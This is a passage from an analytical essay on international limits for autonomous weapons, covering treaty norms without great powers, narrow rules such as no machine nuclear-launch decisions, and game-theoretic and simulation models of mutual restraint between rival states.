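If Russia and the United States stay out of a treaty, these pressures would have to work on them from outside. In *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), the political scientist Adam Bower explains how they might. He studied the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the statute of the International Criminal Court, both of which went ahead without the United States, Russia or China.

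A state that refuses a treaty still has to deal with the many states that joined it. Members raise the rule at the UN and in alliances, and the outsider ends up explaining why it has not joined. If it pleads special circumstances, it concedes that the rule is the normal standard. Its own officials can then cite the rule in arguments over budgets and doctrine, and allies bound by the treaty may be unable to join operations that would breach it. The outsider can end up following much of the rule without signing, as the United States largely did with landmines for long periods.

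The process needs a rule clear enough to invoke and many members, including some whose cooperation the outsider values. Members that never had the weapon add votes but little pressure. The process is slow and usually brings partial compliance, and a government that feels threatened can reverse it with one decision.

According to Edwards, a US working paper argued before the November conference that non-binding rules would avoid separate legal regimes that apply only to the countries that ratify a treaty. Bower's theory suggests that this division would be a problem for the United States too, since it fights alongside allies who might join the treaty. A critic can instead take the US argument as proof that a treaty would not affect countries that stay out of it.

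Campaigners against other weapons acted on a similar judgement. World Politics Review's *A Better Path to a Treaty Banning ‘Killer Robots’* reports that the landmine campaign left the CCW after one failed review conference, in 1996, and the cluster munition campaign left after one attempt, in 2006. The campaign against autonomous weapons had spent ten years there when the article appeared, and the 2026 conference extended the talks to 2028. If Bower is right, the absence of Russia and the United States from a new treaty would matter less than the campaign's long stay in the CCW implies.

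### Whether stigma only follows uselessness

Critics say armies did not much want the gas they gave up, and they can extend this point to stigma in general. On this view, condemnation is a sign that a weapon has little military value, and it does not restrain armies by itself. Sauer concedes much of this. He calls blinding lasers an "exotic niche capability" and says that armies could at least partly replace mines and cluster munitions with other weapons, but he denies that the same is true of autonomy.

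Price's work suggests in reply that armies make weapons useful by buying them, training with them and learning from failure, so a weapon's usefulness is not fixed in advance. Armies do less of this with a stigmatised weapon. Gas may have looked like a poor weapon in 1939 partly because officers had spent twenty years regarding it as different from other weapons. But the same record also fits the view that gas was a poor weapon regardless of stigma. A better test would be a weapon that armies clearly valued but chose not to use. Anti-personnel mines, which armies had bought by the million, come closer to that than gas or lasers.

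Sauer's different reply, which does not depend on the history, is that armies under a duty of control would keep automated defence against munitions, and software could still navigate, search and track. Human Rights Watch adds that weapons with a person in the loop already allow precise attacks and keep soldiers out of danger. States that follow the rule would therefore give up much less than the full value of autonomy, and a modest stigma might be enough to outweigh the remaining advantage of breaking it.

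Armies that follow the rule would lose speed in attack and the ability to keep fighting without a radio link. On the second loss, Human Rights Watch argues that a weapon that can't be recalled may make poor choices, which is true but does not help a pilot whose drone has lost its signal. The pilot can partly make up for the loss by marking a target while the link still works and letting software steer the last stretch. A person still chooses the target, but this fails if jamming begins before the drone is close enough for the pilot to see one.

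## The view that only narrow, clear rules will last

Some analysts agree with the critics that military competition will defeat a general duty of human control, but think rivals could still keep to a few specific limits. These limits, such as "no machine may order a nuclear launch", would be clear and narrow enough that a breach is obvious.

Paul Scharre is the best-known proponent of this view. A former US Army Ranger, he led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, and he is now vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. In an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, he judged a total ban unrealistic because armies have too much to gain from the weapons. "I think the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield," he said. But he thinks people must stay in control of war, and he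 looks for limits that could survive military competition.

In *Taming the Terminator* (2025), the legal scholar Cheng-chi Chang similarly proposes bans on a few high-risk uses, such as autonomous control of nuclear weapons, together with optional technical standards and national laws. Chang doubts that one rule could fit every weapon, because people's roles in operating them vary so much.

### Why rivals settle on simple lines

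The idea goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling, who asked in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how enemies limit a war when they can hardly negotiate. Britain and Germany both held large stocks of poison gas in the Second World War, and neither used it against the other's troops. Schelling's explanation was that "no gas" is a limit each side can find alone and expect the other to find too. "Some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom, and enemies cannot settle those questions without talking. If one army used gas only in defence, its opponent could not tell whether this was a new limit or the end of all limits, and would probably reply with gas.

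Such a line need not be logical. Scharre and Megan Lamberth observe in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that it is not obvious why being blinded by a laser is worse than being killed. Yet the ban on blinding lasers is clear about what it forbids, and it has held.

They argue that a "no AI" rule could never work in the same way, because people disagree about what counts as AI and armies use it for many tasks, from maintenance scheduling to image analysis. They compare it to promising in the late nineteenth century to fight without industry. No state could have kept that promise, but states did try to limit particular industrial products, including submarines, exploding bullets and gas, and some of those limits lasted.

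A duty of meaningful human control is closer to a rule that allows some use of gas than to a complete ban on it. Sauer's version, for instance, sets different standards for a frigate at sea and a tank in a city. CNAS found that wartime rules which allowed a weapon in some circumstances but not others tended to collapse. The detailed nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted better, but they had only two parties and covered weapons in peacetime.

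Defenders of the duty can point to an exception in the same study. The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions look like total bans, but their definitions contain complicated exceptions. A treaty could likewise forbid all weapons without human control and write exceptions for the frigate and the tank into its definitions. Scharre and Lamberth think this works for existing weapons, but that drafters of rules for new weapons usually guess wrong about the technology. They advise those drafters to describe a weapon's purpose and leave out technical details. A duty of human control would partly follow that advice, since it describes what people must do and would not become obsolete when the software changes.

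### Four tests for a rule

Scharre and Lamberth ask both whether states want a limit and whether they could keep it. Four tests follow from their analysis.

- **A breach is obvious.** Each side knows where the line is and can see when the other has crossed it.
- **The military cost is low.** Armies can obey the rule in combat and still fight nearly as well. Scharre and Lamberth consider a weapon's military value the most important influence on whether states want to limit it.
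- **Both sides fear the same outcome.** Each expects to suffer if the limit fails, for example because the enemy would respond in kind.
- **Few states need to agree.** Two governments can strike a bargain that fifty could not, and a weapon that only a few countries can build is easier to limit.

The list leaves out stigma and legal status, which both matter a great deal to campaigners. Scharre and Lamberth think that fear of retaliation restrains armies in the heat of war but international condemnation does not, which contradicts the case for stigma. They also found that an agreement's legal status has little or no effect on whether it succeeds. States have broken binding treaties in wartime, while Washington and Moscow both held back from neutron bombs without any formal agreement. If they are right, the dispute in Geneva over the words "negotiate" and "protocol" mattered less than either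 side believed.

The table applies the tests to five proposed rules. The ratings are judgements, and some are close.

| Proposed rule | Breach obvious? | Military cost low? | Same outcome feared? | Few states needed? | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No machine decision to launch nuclear weapons | Clear line, hidden breach | Yes | Yes | Yes, nine have the weapons | US-Chinese statement of 2024; clause in a US Senate committee's bill |
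| No autonomous weapons aimed at people | Fairly clear line, breach hard to prove | No | Partly | No | Proposed, not agreed |
| No weapons with unpredictable effects | No | Yes in peacetime, less so in war | Yes | No | Proposed, not agreed |
| Limits on place and duration | Only at natural boundaries | Depends on the limit | Partly | No | Proposed, not agreed |
| Rules for encounters between unmanned craft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, two could start | Proposed; US and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents |

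### No machine decision to launch nuclear weapons

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty and set up no way to check compliance. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar promise in 2022.

States give up little by accepting this rule. Scharre gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel whose screen reported in 1983 that the United States had launched five missiles. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five, and he did not report the warning as an attack. The warning was false. Scharre doubts that a machine would have shown the same judgement, because nobody has data from a real nuclear surprise attack to train or test one on. Engineers can count a self-driving car's mistakes on the road, but they have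 no comparable way to test a machine that decides whether a nuclear war has begun. A general who wants weapons that work has reason to refuse such a machine even if the enemy has one.

The rule is clear, but it does poorly on the test that matters most to Schelling's followers, which is whether states can see a violation. CNAS concedes that an adversary probably could not observe what part AI plays in another country's nuclear command. The rule may hold anyway, because a state has less need to watch a rival that would gain little by cheating. The NSCAI's support for an unverifiable nuclear pledge makes sense for the same reason.

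A state can also keep the rule and lose most of its benefit. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from signs such as blood bank stocks. According to Scharre, KGB officers earned credit for filing reports, so they filled the system with worthless data. He imagines a modern successor that puts the probability of attack at 70% without a reliable explanation. A president with a few minutes to respond would still make the decision, as the rule requires, but would have little to go on except that estimate.

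On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which would bar the US military from using AI or autonomous systems for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the draft does not stop AI from choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid in a separate bill. The House committee's version is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang considered the Senate text's prospects uncertain. In the autumn, Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) was still urging legislators to include firm limits in the final act. If the clause becomes law, it will bind later presidents until Congress repeals it, whereas a president can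 drop a joint statement at will.

It is unclear whether Washington and Beijing still regard the 2024 statement as in force. After the Shenzhen meeting in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne. That would cover a nuclear launch, but his reported remarks did not mention nuclear weapons, so they do not reaffirm the statement. Bessent also said the two countries' competition over AI would not affect the understanding. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could explicitly repeat the nuclear commitment.

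### No autonomous weapons aimed at people

Since 2021 the ICRC has asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Guterres has called such targeting "a moral line that must not be crossed", as Blanchard recalls in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*. A rule of "no people" sounds as simple as "no gas". It would still let machines attack missiles, radars and tanks, so armies would lose less than under a ban on all autonomous weapons.

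In battle, the distinction between targeting people and targeting vehicles is unclear. A tank has a crew, and a drone that hits a supply truck kills the driver. States could limit the rule to weapons designed to detect people rather than vehicles, but a machine could then lawfully attack a soldier on a motorcycle, though not one on foot.

The rule would also put an army at a disadvantage in a war like the one in Ukraine. Scharre said in October 2025 that both sides had tens of thousands of drones at the front, most of them under remote control. The rule would still allow those, but it would not let a drone finish an attack on infantry after the enemy had jammed its link. Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, adds that autonomous weapons can help an army that is short of soldiers. The rule would hurt such an army most, and that army would often be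 the weaker side.

A drone's autonomy can't be seen from outside, so CNAS suggests limiting something visible instead. States worried about swarms of small drones that hunt people could prohibit all small armed drones, whatever their software. Cold War negotiators similarly banned whole classes of missiles because counting missiles was easier than checking which ones carried nuclear warheads. But to rule out autonomous drones this way, armies would also have to give up the piloted ones that both sides in Ukraine depend on. A narrower ban would require them to give up less but would be much harder to check.

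Agreement among a few governments would also not be enough, because dozens of states, as well as armed groups, can get cheap drones. Russia and Ukraine would have to accept the rule while fighting each other. Soldiers on both sides would benefit if it held, but autonomous attacks on infantry, unlike nuclear war, do not threaten either government with destruction.

The prospects in Geneva have worsened. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) considered the CCW experts' final report a sufficient basis for negotiations, although the report did not reflect all the group's progress. Løvold called the report heavily watered down. At the November conference, diplomats argued over whether a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, and create new rules only "where necessary". A ban on targeting people would be a new rule,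 so its supporters would have to show that it is necessary as well as avoid a veto.

### Predictable effects, and limits on place and time

The ICRC also wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently predict. For the rest, it recommends limits on their targets, the area they cover and how long they stay active.

Few officers would defend an unpredictable weapon, so armies give up little in peacetime by accepting the ban on unpredictability. But predictability is a matter of degree, and the evidence for it lies in test records that armies keep secret. Each government would judge its own weapons and find them predictable. Scharre and Michael Horowitz, in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), explain why this judgement is least reliable just before and during a war, when it matters most. Machine-learning systems can perform well in trials and then fail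 badly when conditions change. An army that expects its rival to field a system first is tempted to shorten the trials, especially at such times. Every army would fear the resulting accidents, yet each would have a reason to believe that its own tests were good enough.

Limits on area and time are easier to define, and commanders already set them when they choose where a weapon may search and how much fuel it carries. But any particular figure is arbitrary. If states allowed thirty minutes of autonomous searching, an army under pressure would find reasons for forty, and its enemy would have no obvious point at which to object. Schelling's reasoning supports boundaries that people can recognise without a treaty, such as a coastline or the edge of a town. "No autonomous attack in cities" would be a better rule than a limit in minutes, and it would protect the most civilians. Still, it would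 resemble the old restrictions on bombing, which let armies bomb some places, and the armies steadily added more. An observer who saw a drone strike a city street would also have to find out whether a person had aimed it.

Both kinds of limit are more useful as orders an army gives its own forces than as agreements between enemies. A commander who restricts a weapon to a small area for an hour gets a weapon that behaves as intended, whether or not the enemy does the same. Chang's optional testing standards would work similarly.

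### Rules for encounters between unmanned craft

Rival forces already meet regularly without fighting, in places such as the South China Sea, the Black Sea and the border between India and China. According to CNAS's 2021 study, these encounters could change when the craft have no crews. A captain can act on an instruction like "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can disregard it if it no longer makes sense. An autonomous ship does what it was programmed to do, even in situations its programmers did not foresee, so a government that sends one into a crisis limits its own options.

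Horowitz and Scharre would reduce this danger with confidence-building measures, steps that states take to build trust and avoid unintended war, usually by sharing information or giving notice of their actions. One model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. The American and Soviet navies had been harassing each other's ships, and agreed to keep clear, signal their intentions and not stage mock attacks. CNAS's later study suggests similar rules for autonomous ships near other vessels, and signals that an armed machine would give before using more force.

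This proposal passes all four tests. Other states can see how a ship behaves, so they need not inspect its software, and each navy can program its ships in its own way. Keeping a safe distance in peacetime gives up almost no military advantage. Both governments fear a war that starts by accident, and the United States and China could agree on rules for the Pacific without waiting for other states. A navy could change its ships' behaviour overnight with a software update, as Scharre and Lamberth warn, but the change would be visible the next time two ships met.

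The rule does so well partly because it avoids the hardest question, which is whether a person must make the decisions. It governs only how machines behave. Once a war began, the rule would lapse and the machines could attack as their owners wished.

The closest Washington and Beijing have come to such rules is an agreement to talk. In September 2026 the White House announced that Trump and Xi would set up a channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) describes China's account of the same talks, in which Xi offered to continue a dialogue on AI and to jointly prevent its misuse. Officials could use such a channel to ask whether a drone's dangerous manoeuvre was an order or a fault, but only after the manoeuvre and without agreed rules by which to judge it.

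### Whether narrow rules forbid only what nobody wants

The tests seem to favour trivial rules. If a limit lasts only when armies lose little by obeying it, lasting limits will forbid things that armies can easily do without. The results partly support this, since the two proposals that do best on the tests would not have saved any of the people autonomous drones have killed in Ukraine.

Scharre and Lamberth reply that such rules still require states to give up some military advantage, even if it is small. The threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks, which restrict sight and breathing and spoil the soldiers' aim. An army that gives up gas loses that advantage, and most have done so because they expected the enemy to respond in kind. Nuclear automation has also had some appeal. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders after an attack had killed the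 leadership, although it reportedly kept a few officers in the process. As missiles get faster and leaders have less time to respond, other governments may want similar systems. It is easier for them to promise human control now, before they have built such systems and trained people to depend on them.

A separate defence of narrow rules is that small agreements lead to larger ones. CNAS thinks the 1997 landmine treaty helped make the 2008 ban on cluster munitions possible, and that each nuclear treaty between Washington and Moscow made the next more likely. The 1972 naval agreement shows how this might work, because the two navies met regularly to discuss incidents for the rest of the Cold War and officers got used to raising complaints there. But states that signed one treaty may have signed the next because they favoured such limits all along, in which case the first treaty did not cause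 the second. The CCW's members also agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, and three decades later that has not helped them agree even to negotiate about autonomous weapons.

Blanchard reports that some policymakers see declarations and guidelines as steps in a long process that shape behaviour and prepare the ground for law, while others fear that modest measures will take the place of stronger ones. Schelling's own logic supports the second group's concern, because a conspicuous line also marks out what is allowed. The ban on blinding lasers permits lasers that dazzle temporarily. Likewise, a government that has promised to keep people in charge of "major" military operations can cite that promise when asked about its drones.

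This danger is greatest where a broader rule was achievable. Russia and the United States would not accept one at the CCW in November 2026, so a nuclear pledge or a naval agreement between great powers would not displace any wider limit on them. States that want a treaty on human control can negotiate it separately while Washington and Beijing work on the narrower rules. The risk is with the governments in between, such as Germany and France, whose membership would give a treaty much of its influence. If they accept the great powers' short list of rules as sufficient, they have a respectable reason to stay out of the treaty.

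Narrow rules also do nothing about the danger that worries Scharre most, a "battlefield singularity" in which machines escalate a clash before people can intervene. He thinks it is decades away and compares it to the sudden crashes that automated trading has caused in stock markets. Exchanges use circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too violently, but no equivalent body can halt a war. Scharre told Rodriguez that a speed limit on warfare was an appealing idea but admitted, "I don't know how you do that in practice". Unlike the nuclear and naval rules, a speed limit would have no natural threshold, would seriously disadvantage those who obeyed it in battle and would be almost impossible to monitor.

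## Whether mutual restraint can be a stable choice

At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, Dutch defence minister Ruben Brekelmans told Reuters that governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with their adversaries. According to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), 35 of the 85 countries there signed 20 non-binding principles, one of which affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed vaguer texts at two earlier summits. Brekelmans also said that the speed of Russia and China made work on responsible use more urgent. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, that work would achieve nothing, because both sides abandon restraint whatever they have signed. Rivals who meet repeatedly can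 maintain restraint under certain conditions, which simple arithmetic can specify fairly exactly.

### The game played once

Suppose two rival armies, A and B, each choose between restraint (keeping people in control of attacks) and defection (letting machines decide). The scores show how good each outcome is for each side.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
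| **A defects** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call the 5 for defecting alone the temptation (T), the 3 for joint restraint the reward (R), the 1 for joint defection the punishment (P), and the 0 for restraining alone the sucker's payoff (S). Any scores with T > R > P > S produce the same dilemma.

If B restrains, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by restraining. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by restraining. A does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each instead of 3. Joint defection is the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Inspections would not help here, because A gains most from defecting when it is certain that B is restraining.

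*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of scenarios for testing how AI models behave, includes a version of this game about autonomous weapons. The defence minister of a mid-sized state has prototype drones that can kill without human confirmation, and so does the main rival. If both accept a verifiable limit, they keep rough parity. If only the rival cheats, its swarms outmatch the minister's piloted aircraft, and the minister takes the blame. If both press ahead, they pay for an arms race and risk accidents.

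### The game played again and again

*IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper on races for dangerous technologies, points out that many models of arms races have a fixed end, although real competition goes on for an unknown time. Such models cannot show whether the threat of joint defection would keep both sides restrained.

Suppose instead that the game has many rounds, and that each army restrains itself until it notices the other cheating, and after that defects for good. The outcome then also depends on *d*, the weight between 0 and 1 that a government gives the next round relative to this one, and *q*, the probability that the other side notices cheating in any one round.

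An army that cheats gains T − R at once. If the other side notices, the cheat loses R − P in every later round. All the later rounds together count for d/(1 − d) times as much as the present one, so the expected loss is q × (R − P) × d/(1 − d). Restraint holds if this loss is at least as large as the gain, or

d × q × (R − P) ≥ (T − R) × (1 − d).

The table gives the smallest *d* that satisfies this condition, with R = 3 and P = 1.

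| Temptation (T) | Chance of noticing (q) | Smallest d for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 3.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

At d = 0.5, a government cares as much about all later rounds together as about the present one. Even if cheating brings a large advantage, two armies that always notice it can therefore keep the rule as long as d is at least 0.5 for both governments, which is a modest requirement in peacetime.

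If an army has a one-in-four chance each round of noticing that its enemy's drones have stopped asking for approval (q = 0.25), detection takes four rounds on average. The cheating side gains 5 points in each of those rounds. To resist cheating, a government must give all future rounds together four times the weight of the current one, which corresponds to d = 0.8. Technical and political factors determine *q*.

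When T is 3.5, cheating gains an army only half a point. This might be the case if the rule already lets the army automate its missile defences and it loses little by having a person choose the other targets. A government then keeps the rule even if it values the future only a quarter as much as the present. The last row shows that a rule with a small temptation and poor detection requires governments to place the same minimum weight on the future as a rule with a large temptation and perfect detection. This quantifies the case for nuclear pledges that nobody can verify.

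The length of a round, meaning the time the other side takes to notice and respond, also matters. A government that values next year's payoffs at 0.8 of this year's values those two years away at 0.64. With a one-in-four chance of detection per round, it would keep the rule against a rival that could respond within a year but break it against one that needed two. Having tested autonomous software in reserve lets an army respond quickly, which makes its threat to do so more convincing, but it also lets the army cheat quickly.

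Defecting for good is a harsh punishment, and a single mistake can trigger it. If an army wrongly concludes in one round out of twenty that its enemy has cheated, restraint ends after twenty rounds on average even though nobody broke the rule. The armies could return to restraint after a while, but a shorter punishment deters less. With T at 5 and perfect detection, a punishment of two rounds raises the *d* needed for restraint from 0.5 to about 0.62.

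### Why war shortens horizons

The weight *d* combines a government's patience with its belief that there will be a next round. Suppose a government would value the next round at 0.9 if it were sure to survive until then. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of surviving, its *d* is 0.45, and it breaks the first rule in the table. At a 20% chance, its *d* is 0.18, and it breaks even the rule that is almost no burden to keep.

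A known end has a similar effect. If both armies know which round is the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so both cheat. Restraint in the round before then can't preserve restraint in the last, so both cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Wars seldom have a known end, which gives restraint some protection. Two armies in a long war of attrition that expect to face each other next year may have a higher *d* than two armies in a three-day advance on a capital.

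Restraint also weakens in peacetime if an army expects its rival to drop the rule on the first day of a war, because keeping the rule beforehand won't protect it in that war. The army still has reasons to hold back, such as avoiding accidents and an expensive arms race, but it will want the weapons ready. This fits the critics' claim that mutual restraint is unstable better than their claim that the rule disarms scrupulous states.

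### When joint restraint is everyone's first choice

In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. For the two armies, this makes R 4, T 3, P 2 and S 0. Each army now prefers joint restraint even to being the only one with autonomous weapons. A government might rank the outcomes this way if it expected, as Sauer does, that its lead would vanish as soon as others copied the software, or if it feared losing control of a crisis.

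The game has two equilibria, joint restraint and joint defection, so a government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival restrains with probability *p*, the expected payoff is 4p for restraint and 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, for defection. Restraint is the better choice when *p* is above two thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to keep the rule will therefore defect, even though both would prefer joint restraint.

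Evidence of the rival's good conduct is worth more in a stag hunt than in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which applies the stag hunt to a race for superintelligent AI under the name "trust dilemma", notes that verification does not change the payoffs. Each side would still defect if the other did, but each can now see that the other has not. Smaller steps can also make each side more confident that the other will hold back, such as the "Autonomous Incidents Agreement" that *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes on the model of the 1972 naval agreement. Starting is difficult because, as Uppsala University (2026) argues, verification itself depends on mutual trust at a time when both sides feel vulnerable.

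Several writers on the US-China rivalry over AI in general think rivals have more to gain from restraint than talk of a race implies. A commentary in Fortune (2026) likens the rivalry to a stag hunt in which the prize for cooperating includes preventing mistakes, such as reckless use of AI in conflicts. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, call mutual restraint on the most advanced AI the rational choice for each state.

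The same weapon can produce both games. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives an example in which building nuclear weapons costs a state 1 point, and a state that has them alone can take 2 from its opponent. A state gains 1 if it builds alone, but both sides lose 1 if both build, so building is a prisoner's dilemma. Using the weapons is closer to a stag hunt when each side could destroy the other. A rule of human control mainly governs use. Rivals could each feel compelled to develop autonomous weapons and still both prefer that neither side use them. The comparison with nuclear weapons is limited, though, because a drone that hunts infantry does not bring mutual destruction.

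### Why many players make restraint harder

The two-army games make mutual restraint look more stable than it is, because a government may face many rivals. Suppose a government in a stag hunt faces ten rivals, believes each is 95% likely to restrain, and expects a single cheat to spoil the result. If the ten decide independently, the chance that all of them restrain is about 60%, below the two thirds the government needs to choose restraint.

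Punishing a state that breaks the rule can also alarm states that kept it. An army can limit its use of autonomous weapons to the enemy that cheated, but it has to buy them first, and its other neighbours see the purchase. Arjun Uppal's 2026 study for the Centre for Land Warfare Studies in New Delhi describes how India could use such weapons on its disputed border with China and along the line that divides it from Pakistan in Kashmir. Weapons bought to match China would worry Pakistan, even if Pakistan had kept the rule.

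Armed groups weaken mutual restraint further, because many of them have no reason to care whether a state restrains itself. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, noted that crude autonomous weapons would be good enough for such groups and, unlike nuclear weapons, need no rare materials or large state programme that other governments could block. A state may still follow the rule with other states while it fights groups that ignore it, as armies do with other laws of war, but not because of reciprocity.

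### What fast machines do to joint defection

Altmann and Sauer argue that an arms race in autonomous weapons would leave both sides worse off. The weapons' main advantage is speed, so each side has a reason to remove the pause in which someone might notice a mistake.

They describe a crisis in which two rivals have deployed swarms close to each other. The software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and may have to strike back before it loses its own weapons. It could mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame. Neither side can rehearse the encounter, because neither has the other's software. They compare this to two booksellers on Amazon in 2011, whose pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in. During the Cold War, sunlight on clouds and a training tape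 loaded by accident both produced false warnings of nuclear attack, and people had between ten minutes and several hours to check them.

Altmann and Sauer limit their claim to conflicts in which both sides have autonomous weapons. A state that sends autonomous drones against an enemy without them does not run the same risk, so the danger gives it no reason to hold back. Their evidence comes from markets and past false alarms, because in 2017 there were no battles between autonomous swarms to study.

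In the repeated game, their argument implies a lower P, the score for joint defection, which makes the threat of it more frightening. But if P falls from 1 to 0.5, with T at 5 and perfect detection, the required *d* drops only from 0.5 to 0.44. If P falls below S, say to −1, the game becomes chicken. An army facing a defector now does better to hold back and take 0 than to retaliate and take −1. Its threat to retaliate becomes less credible, and the first side to commit to autonomous weapons benefits. A catastrophic joint outcome can therefore make restraint less stable.

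Other parts of the article also suggest that restraint may be unstable. Altmann and Sauer think that swarms strengthen the case for a surprise attack, because they are cheap, spare the attacker's soldiers and are hard to defend against. That raises T. An army that must use its weapons or lose them gives less weight to the future, which lowers *d*. Altmann and Sauer concluded that states should agree on a legally binding ban before a clear division emerged between those that had the weapons and those that did not. That division has since become clearer with the weapons' use in Ukraine.

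### A simulated race between two nations

The most detailed model built for this subject is a computer simulation in Laura Wilmes's master's thesis, *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (2023), written at Delft University of Technology and the Dutch research institute TNO. It adapts an older model of the American and Soviet nuclear build-up. NATO's research organisation published a shorter version, *Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024).

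In the model, Nation A is the leading power, with a larger economy, better technology and more autonomous weapons at the start. Nation B is poorer but growing faster. Each estimates the other's arsenal, with an error of up to about 25%, decides how far ahead it wants to be and buys weapons accordingly, which prompts the other to buy more. The model represents A's stricter ethics by having A use more operators for its autonomous systems than B does and train them for longer.

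Wilmes and van Waas ran the 30-year simulation 5,000 times with different starting values and counted an arms race whenever a nation's defence spending rose by more than half within five years. They then tested two policies. In one, both nations cap autonomy at level five of a ten-level scale, where the machine carries out its own suggestion after a person approves it. In the other, nation A obstructs nation B's access to money, scientists and components.

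| Policy | Runs with an arms race | Races that A wins | Runs without a race that A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% |
| Both cap autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% |
| A obstructs B | 10% | 87% | 85% |

The cap makes races rarer, but A loses most of those that remain. When the two cannot compete on the quality of their software, they compete on numbers, and B can field more weapons because each needs fewer people. The timing of the cap did not change this. Obstruction works much better for A, and if B obstructs A in return, the races disappear. Even then, B wins 3% of the runs, those in which A's crews are especially large. Wilmes describes this as the case in which the stronger nation requires "too much" human control. The NATO paper says A might be well advised to reconsider standards that seriously hold it back, after weighing the effect on its reputation.

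Critics of the human control norm could quote that sentence with some justification, but the result depends largely on the model's assumptions. The winner is the nation whose number of weapons multiplied by their average effectiveness is highest after 30 years, and effectiveness depends on technical sophistication and the level of autonomy. In the model, extra operators cost money and add nothing to the score. They never stop an attack on friendly troops or notice that the enemy has fooled a sensor. If human control is only an expense, a nation that spends more on it will fall behind.

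The cap is also a poor test of a treaty. Both nations obey it, so the simulation does not show what happens when one cheats. And although both must have a person approve attacks, A still uses larger crews than B. A's losses come from that difference, and a rule requiring both sides to use similar crews would shrink it. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that bringing B's standards closer to A's could make races less intense.

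The model also leaves out war, diplomacy, trade and all other countries. Its percentages are shares of runs, and some runs start from unlikely values, so a race in 40% of runs does not mean a 40% chance of a race. The most transferable result may be that races are rarer when the two nations react slowly to each other's purchases.

### Two games between India and China

Uppal also uses formal games in which India and China already have autonomous weapons, and defection means attacking first. If one side attacks and the other only defends, the attacker gets 3 and the defender gets 0, though Uppal in one place gives the defender 1. Both get 2 if both defend and 1 if both attack. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack.

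Uppal then assumes that the victim's machines strike back at once, which lowers the attacker's payoff from 3 to 1 and raises the victim's from 0 to 1. With these payoffs, an army that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have had, so it is no longer tempted to attack. Uppal nevertheless concludes that escalation becomes more likely, because commanders lose time to think, machines misread signals and leaders take more risks when no soldiers are exposed. These dangers resemble the ones Altmann and Sauer describe, but the payoffs don't include them.

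The other game has the same gap. One state can accept the present situation or make a threat. If it makes a threat, the other can give in or escalate, and if the other escalates, the first can back down or go to war. Peace scores 0 for each state, war −1 for each, and backing down or giving in −2 for the state that does it. A threat would lead to war, so the first state does better to make none. Uppal nevertheless calls conflict the default, after assuming that a swarm crosses the border and the other side's machines react as programmed. The only credible stabiliser in the study is a shared understanding, including joint operating rules and recognised limits on what autonomous weapons may do.

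### Where the payoffs come from

None of these models measures what armies gain or lose by keeping people in control. Their builders choose the scores, and that choice often determines which game the model describes. When Cobben and colleagues had an AI model match 604 risks involving several decision-makers to six standard games, each risk fitted about three games on average. Yet two people who read 30 finished scenarios without seeing any scores agreed on the game in 26 of them. Readers can recognise a prisoner's dilemma in a finished scenario, but its writer first has to judge what each side stands to gain.

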